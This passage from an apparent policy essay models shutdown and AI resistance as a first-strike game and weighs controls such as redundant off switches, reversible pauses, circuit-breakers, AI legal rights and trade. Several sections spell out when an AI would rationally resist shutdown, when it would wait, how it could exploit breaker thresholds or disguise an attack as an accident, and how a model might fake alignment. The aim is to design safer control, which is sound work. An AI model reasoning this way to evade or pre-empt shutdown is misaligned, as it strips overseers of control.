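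False alarms could make this worse. An official who has had to reverse one shutdown may want better evidence before ordering another. Anthropic accepts many false alarms from its own classifiers, which deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. These mistakes do little harm because blocked users get an answer from an older model instead. Withdrawing a model from everyone is far more disruptive, so people will tolerate fewer mistaken shutdowns.

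The events of June may have had the opposite effect on companies. One person told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House, and an analyst quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. A company that gives in sooner would shorten the delay, but it might also be less willing to tell the government about a problem.

Divided authority did little to slow the government in June. The White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency all took part, but they acted in about a day because they needed only one company to comply. In the RAND exercises, officials would have needed many companies to comply, and a global internet shutdown would require network operators in several countries. As an AI spreads and a shutdown becomes more urgent, it also takes longer because more people have to agree to it.

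The argument for delay seems stronger than the argument for haste when the evidence is ambiguous and the developer has to decide. The argument for haste is stronger when a government can force a single company to act, or after people have seen serious harm. None of these cases involved a model that its operators knew was close to escaping control, so nobody has yet had to choose between shutting a model down and losing the ability to do so.

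In the same crisis, people could act too slowly at first and too hastily later. A developer might explain away early signs of danger while it could still stop the model in an afternoon. After an attack, frightened officials might order drastic measures that would no longer work. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. An AI that expected this sequence would have little reason to hurry at first, since it would be safest while people were still arguing about the evidence.

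Government pressure on developers could shorten that early delay, but the rules for applying it are unclear. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most advanced models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. Without published rules, neither a developer nor an AI trying to estimate its risk of being shut down could easily predict what evidence would lead to another order.

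## Proposals for lowering the pressure to strike first

A proposal can lower the pressure to strike first by making peace more valuable (V), a successful surprise attack less valuable (F) or a surprise attack less harmful to its victim (S). But it may also change the other side's payoffs, sometimes for the worse. The table shows these effects at the middle stage of the worked calculation, where an AI that moves first can disable the off switch. W is what a side gets if both attack. V, F, W and S are 100, 60, 40 and 0 for people, and 60, 50, 30 and 0 for the AI. Peace survives small differences of judgment only if the first product is larger than the second.

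| Change | V − F, people × AI | W − S, people × AI | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 30 = 1200 | No |
| Controls survive an attack (people's S rises to 30) | 40 × 10 = 400 | 10 × 30 = 300 | Yes |
| The same, but the controls also make a surprise shutdown work better (people's F rises to 80) | 20 × 10 = 200 | 10 × 30 = 300 | No |
| People can reverse a shutdown (the AI's S rises to 25) | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 5 = 200 | Yes |
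| The same, but a mistaken shutdown also costs people less (people's F rises to 85) | 15 × 10 = 150 | 40 × 5 = 200 | No |
| Both sides gain from trade (V rises by 20 for each) | 60 × 30 = 1800 | 40 × 30 = 1200 | Yes |

The size of each change is as invented as the payoffs.

### Controls that survive an attack

The most direct remedy is to have several separate controls, such as a software command, a physical switch at the data center and a network cutoff that another company operates. Suppose an AI that attacks by surprise has an 80 percent chance of disabling any one control. If there are five independent controls, it has only about a one-in-three chance of disabling them all. If one surviving control is enough to stop the AI, people can risk waiting for better evidence. But if one stolen password can disable all five, the extra four add no protection. Schelling similarly argued that 200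 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

Even imperfect controls can help. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off switch that works only some of the time still gives the AI something to lose by attacking, which lowers its F and raises people's S.

Making an off switch hard to disable has a drawback, since such a switch may also be better at stopping an AI that has done nothing. In his chapter on surprise attack and disarmament, Schelling placed most weapons between those fit only for retaliation and those useful only in a first strike. An ordinary off switch also falls between the two, since people can use it before or after the AI attacks.

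Salib and Goldstein suggest a purely retaliatory measure, a "dead hand" that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. They think this might hurt an AI badly and people only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. People would gain little by using it first, since the AI would keep running on the chips it had. If the threat took 15 off the AI's F and 10 off its W, the products would be 1000 and 800, and peace would hold. But the dead hand would not rescue anyone after an attack, and a false alarm could wreck the AI chip industry.

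*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that automatic shutdown devices fail safe, so that an AI that compromises its device gets disconnected. This is about as close as a shutdown control can come to only retaliating, because the device acts when the AI attacks it and otherwise leaves the AI alone. But operators could still set the device off on purpose, and an outside hacker could make an innocent AI appear to have attacked it.

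Another of Gruetzemacher's measures would give robots hardware that stops them unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews their authorization. An AI that disabled its operators would then lose its robots when the authorization ran out. However, people could also stop the robots by letting the authorization lapse. The AI would see no preparations for this, so each renewal date would be a deadline for it to act.

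### Shutdown that people can reverse

Schelling's remedy of making both sides secure is hard to apply here, because people are unlikely to want to give a possibly hostile AI secure computers of its own. But they could protect its future without giving it the means to fight, by pausing it instead of deleting it, keeping its weights, and promising a review.

Stored weights do not advance the AI's goals, so their value to the AI depends on its chance of running again. In the middle stage, its payoff is 60 from lasting peace and 30 from fighting a shutdown. If it expects at least a 50% chance that people will switch it back on with the same goals, and it loses little from the delay, it does no better by fighting than by accepting the pause. Fear of a pause then gives it no reason to strike first. If it thinks the chance is lower, the promise reduces that fear but does not remove it.

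The table also shows a drawback, which is that people who lose little by pausing an AI will do so on weaker evidence. That may be acceptable if the AI does not resist, since a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken deletion. But an AI that expects frequent pauses and is unsure it will be turned back on still has a reason to resist.

It is harder to say whether the AI could believe people. Once it is off, it cannot check whether its weights still exist or whether anyone has held the review. Before then, it could look at records of how people treated earlier models, but people control those records too. Anthropic's two models came back within three weeks in 2026, which is a good but limited precedent because nobody had suspected them of wanting to escape. If a review found that a model did want to escape, people would have strong reasons not to restore it.

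An honest promise to bring the AI back unchanged would therefore have to depend on the AI passing the review. This would reassure an AI that expected to pass, but not a misaligned one that expected the reviewers to discover its misalignment, which would have the most reason to strike. To reassure that AI too, people would have to promise it some continued existence even after a bad result, such as running it occasionally in a sealed environment, though it might not value that very highly.

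### Automatic breakers and authorized escalation

People could match shutdown to the incident instead of making it milder in general. Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into accidental ones, as when many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately resists control. For accidents, people should use *circuit-breakers*, which trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Against an adversary, they should escalate in deliberate steps, with increasingly senior officials authorizing them, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

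The steps run from isolating a system within one data center, through shutting down networks and groups of data centers, to cutting off power and other critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that people should take a step only when the incident does about as much damage as the step would.

One problem Schelling found in warning systems is that neither side can see what standard of evidence the other will apply. A circuit-breaker could ease this problem because it has a fixed threshold that an AI could inspect and that doesn't drop when an official is tired. People who trust the breaker to act within a second also have less reason to act early themselves. However, a hostile AI that inspects the threshold can learn exactly what it can do without tripping the breaker, and nervous operators can still change the setting.

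The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a breaker checks a system every minute and trips by mistake once in a million checks. One system would then have a false alarm about every two years, but a thousand systems would together have about ten a week. That would be a nuisance if each false alarm idled some servers for an hour, but intolerable if it cut off a country's network. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns. The possible exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

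Quick resets matter to the AI as well. The patient AI in Saklakov's model values its future at 100 if it never faces a shutdown. If a breaker trips on 5 percent of steps and the AI loses only that step's reward each time, its future is still worth 95. If a trip shut the AI down permanently, its future would be worth about 17. An AI can therefore tolerate many false alarms, as long as it believes they are brief.

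The scheme depends on telling accidents from attacks, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and lists the omission as a limitation. A hostile AI would want its attack to look like an accident so that people would reset the breaker. If people mistook a harmless AI for an adversary, they might keep it off for months while searching for hidden copies that did not exist.

Escalating in steps has a similar weakness. It slows down panicked officials, but an AI that sees the first step may expect the last. The AI has reason to wait if it knows that people usually stop at the first step, but if that step usually leads to the others, it has reason to resist at once, while it still can.

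Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing for the harm that drastic shutdowns would do, for example by securing food supplies. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and the threat of one would do more to deter an AI. But like the missile shield in the formal models, such preparations also reduce what their owner would lose by striking first.

### A right not to be shut down

The law could try to make human restraint believable. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems a right not to be needlessly shut down, deleted or given new goals. People could still make the AI work mostly for them, but they would face a legal penalty for harming it. Salib and Goldstein therefore assign a payoff of 1500 instead of 0 to an AI that stays peaceful under such treatment, and 3500 instead of 5000 to people. The AI would get only 1000 by fighting, so it obeys.

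They call this a strange equilibrium because people are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If people left the AI alone instead, it could get 5000 by attacking them but only 3000 by keeping the peace.

The arrangement is also fragile. If a surprise attack in the original game is worth 3999 instead of 5000, the two sides have only 3999 to share when people exploit the AI. The AI needs more than 1000 to obey, and people need more than 3000 to prefer exploiting it, so no division satisfies both.

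This objection depends on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the AI would attack even if humans were peaceful, but in the middle stage of the worked calculation it would not attack peaceful humans. If a legal penalty lowered people's F from 60 to 40 and raised the AI's S from 0 to 20, the products would be 600 and 400, and peace would hold even if people treated the AI well.

Salib and Goldstein's other objection applies in both games. People lose roughly as much from the right as the AI gains, so the more generous the right is, the more they gain by violating it. They also have more reason to violate it if they expect the AI to become stronger, since they may not be able to later. The law does not reassure an AI that foresees this.

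### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that make both sides richer. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, but ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked.

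In one example, each side gains 3 from every completed deal, and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it would have gained by attacking. Trade has raised V, the payoff when neither side attacks, above F, the payoff from striking first, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Either side could still break that peace out of fear. A side that waits while the other attacks gets 1000 less than if it had attacked too. For peace to survive small differences of judgment, V therefore has to exceed F by more than 1000 on each side, which takes more than 2,000 deals.

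Impatience is a bigger problem. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. With their numbers, that is true only for the most patient traders. If each side values the next deal one percent less than the current one, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 300 in total. Each deal would have to be worth more than 50 to make trade better than attack. Real deals might be worth that much, but the argument would then depend on the size of the gains as well as their repetition.

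Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation through trade also requires that there be no fixed last round, since in a last round neither side has any later trade to protect. A company that announces a model's retirement date creates a last round. An AI with contracts and a bank account might behave well for years and still have reason to attack in the final week before its retirement.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In the rocket experiment by Abbink and colleagues, bargaining over money sharply reduced strikes. But in all these cases, each side had something the other wanted.

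Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might still want to trade with people even if it could do every job better than they can, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for something it valued more.

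Salib and Goldstein admit that the benefit of the rights depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of energy, people are using up what it needs. It would then do better to take over the power supply than to trade with them, and the benefit would disappear.

A second worry is that an AI would trade only until it was strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the conflict would come anyway, so in the worst case trade delays it. They accept that the delay could make the conflict worse if the AI used its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on self-improvement without human oversight and on buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny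 AI systems any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

The duties are sensible, but the claim that conflict would come anyway again assumes a prisoner's dilemma. If people and the AI could have kept the peace without giving the AI rights, giving it money and property might make it strong enough to prefer war when it otherwise wouldn't have.

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still take everything an AI produced, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate. They answer the worry that the rights would then be impossible to withdraw by arguing that people would probably unite to override the rights after a frightening incident. They may be right, but an AI that reached the same conclusion would have less reason to trust the rights in a crisis, when that trust is most needed.

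### Slower growth and better measurement

People have less reason to attack early if they don't expect to become much weaker. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In terms of the payoffs, this keeps people's V from falling.

The limit would not have to stop growth. In the earlier two-year example, people preferred war because their chance of winning would fall from 90 to 10 percent. If a limit kept their chance at 30 percent or more, the AI could offer them a deal at least as good as war.

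An AI may see a limit on its growth as a gradual attack. The limit lowers the AI's V if the AI expected to benefit from growing, and a limit that takes effect next month gives it a reason to act this month. Repairs to a failing off switch have the same effects. Both measures are safer while the AI is too weak to resist them. If only some developers observed a limit, people would also still worry about the other developers' models.

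Better measurement addresses disagreement about who would win, the other cause of war that Goldstein stresses. He recommends tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 percent. In the earlier example of overconfidence they added up to 130 percent, so better tests would have to lower the total by only 5 points. Goldstein would also design AI systems to analyze evidence in ways similar to people, so that both sides would interpret test results the same way.

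More information can also increase the pressure to strike first. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds once immobilized a very large share of the B-36 bombers that the United States then relied on for retaliation. It was much safer for the Soviet Union to know that this could happen than to know when it had happened. Similarly, an AI that learned that the off switch was temporarily broken would have a reason to act before it was repaired. In the rocket experiment, players who could not see each other's arsenals struck far less often than players who could.

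If the engineers in the opening case had run their test a year earlier, they could have repaired the switch without rushing. Measuring long-term trends early is therefore safer than getting precise information about a temporary weakness.

### Goals that rule out an attack

An AI with aligned goals would not want to disable human control even if it were certain to succeed, so its F would be low. It would also rather accept a shutdown than fight one, so its S would be higher than its W. Neither greed nor fear would then give it a reason to strike, and the other proposals would not be needed on the AI's side.

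They would still matter for people, who act on their beliefs about the AI. In the middle stage, people who expect peace to get worse and put V at 70 have a critical risk of only 20 percent. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is misaligned and will attack, they should shut it down, even if it is perfectly aligned. No war follows, because the AI does not resist, but people lose a system that would have served them well.

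Good behavior alone cannot show that an AI is aligned. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude, and the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. People would need evidence that is hard for a misaligned AI to fake, such as findings from studying the internal processes that produce its behavior.

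The strength of the evidence people need depends on what they would lose if they were wrong. If controls raised people's S from 0 to 30 and left F at 60, their critical risk would be 80 percent with V at 100 and 50 percent with V at 70. In either case, they could leave the AI running despite a 30 percent suspicion and keep studying it.
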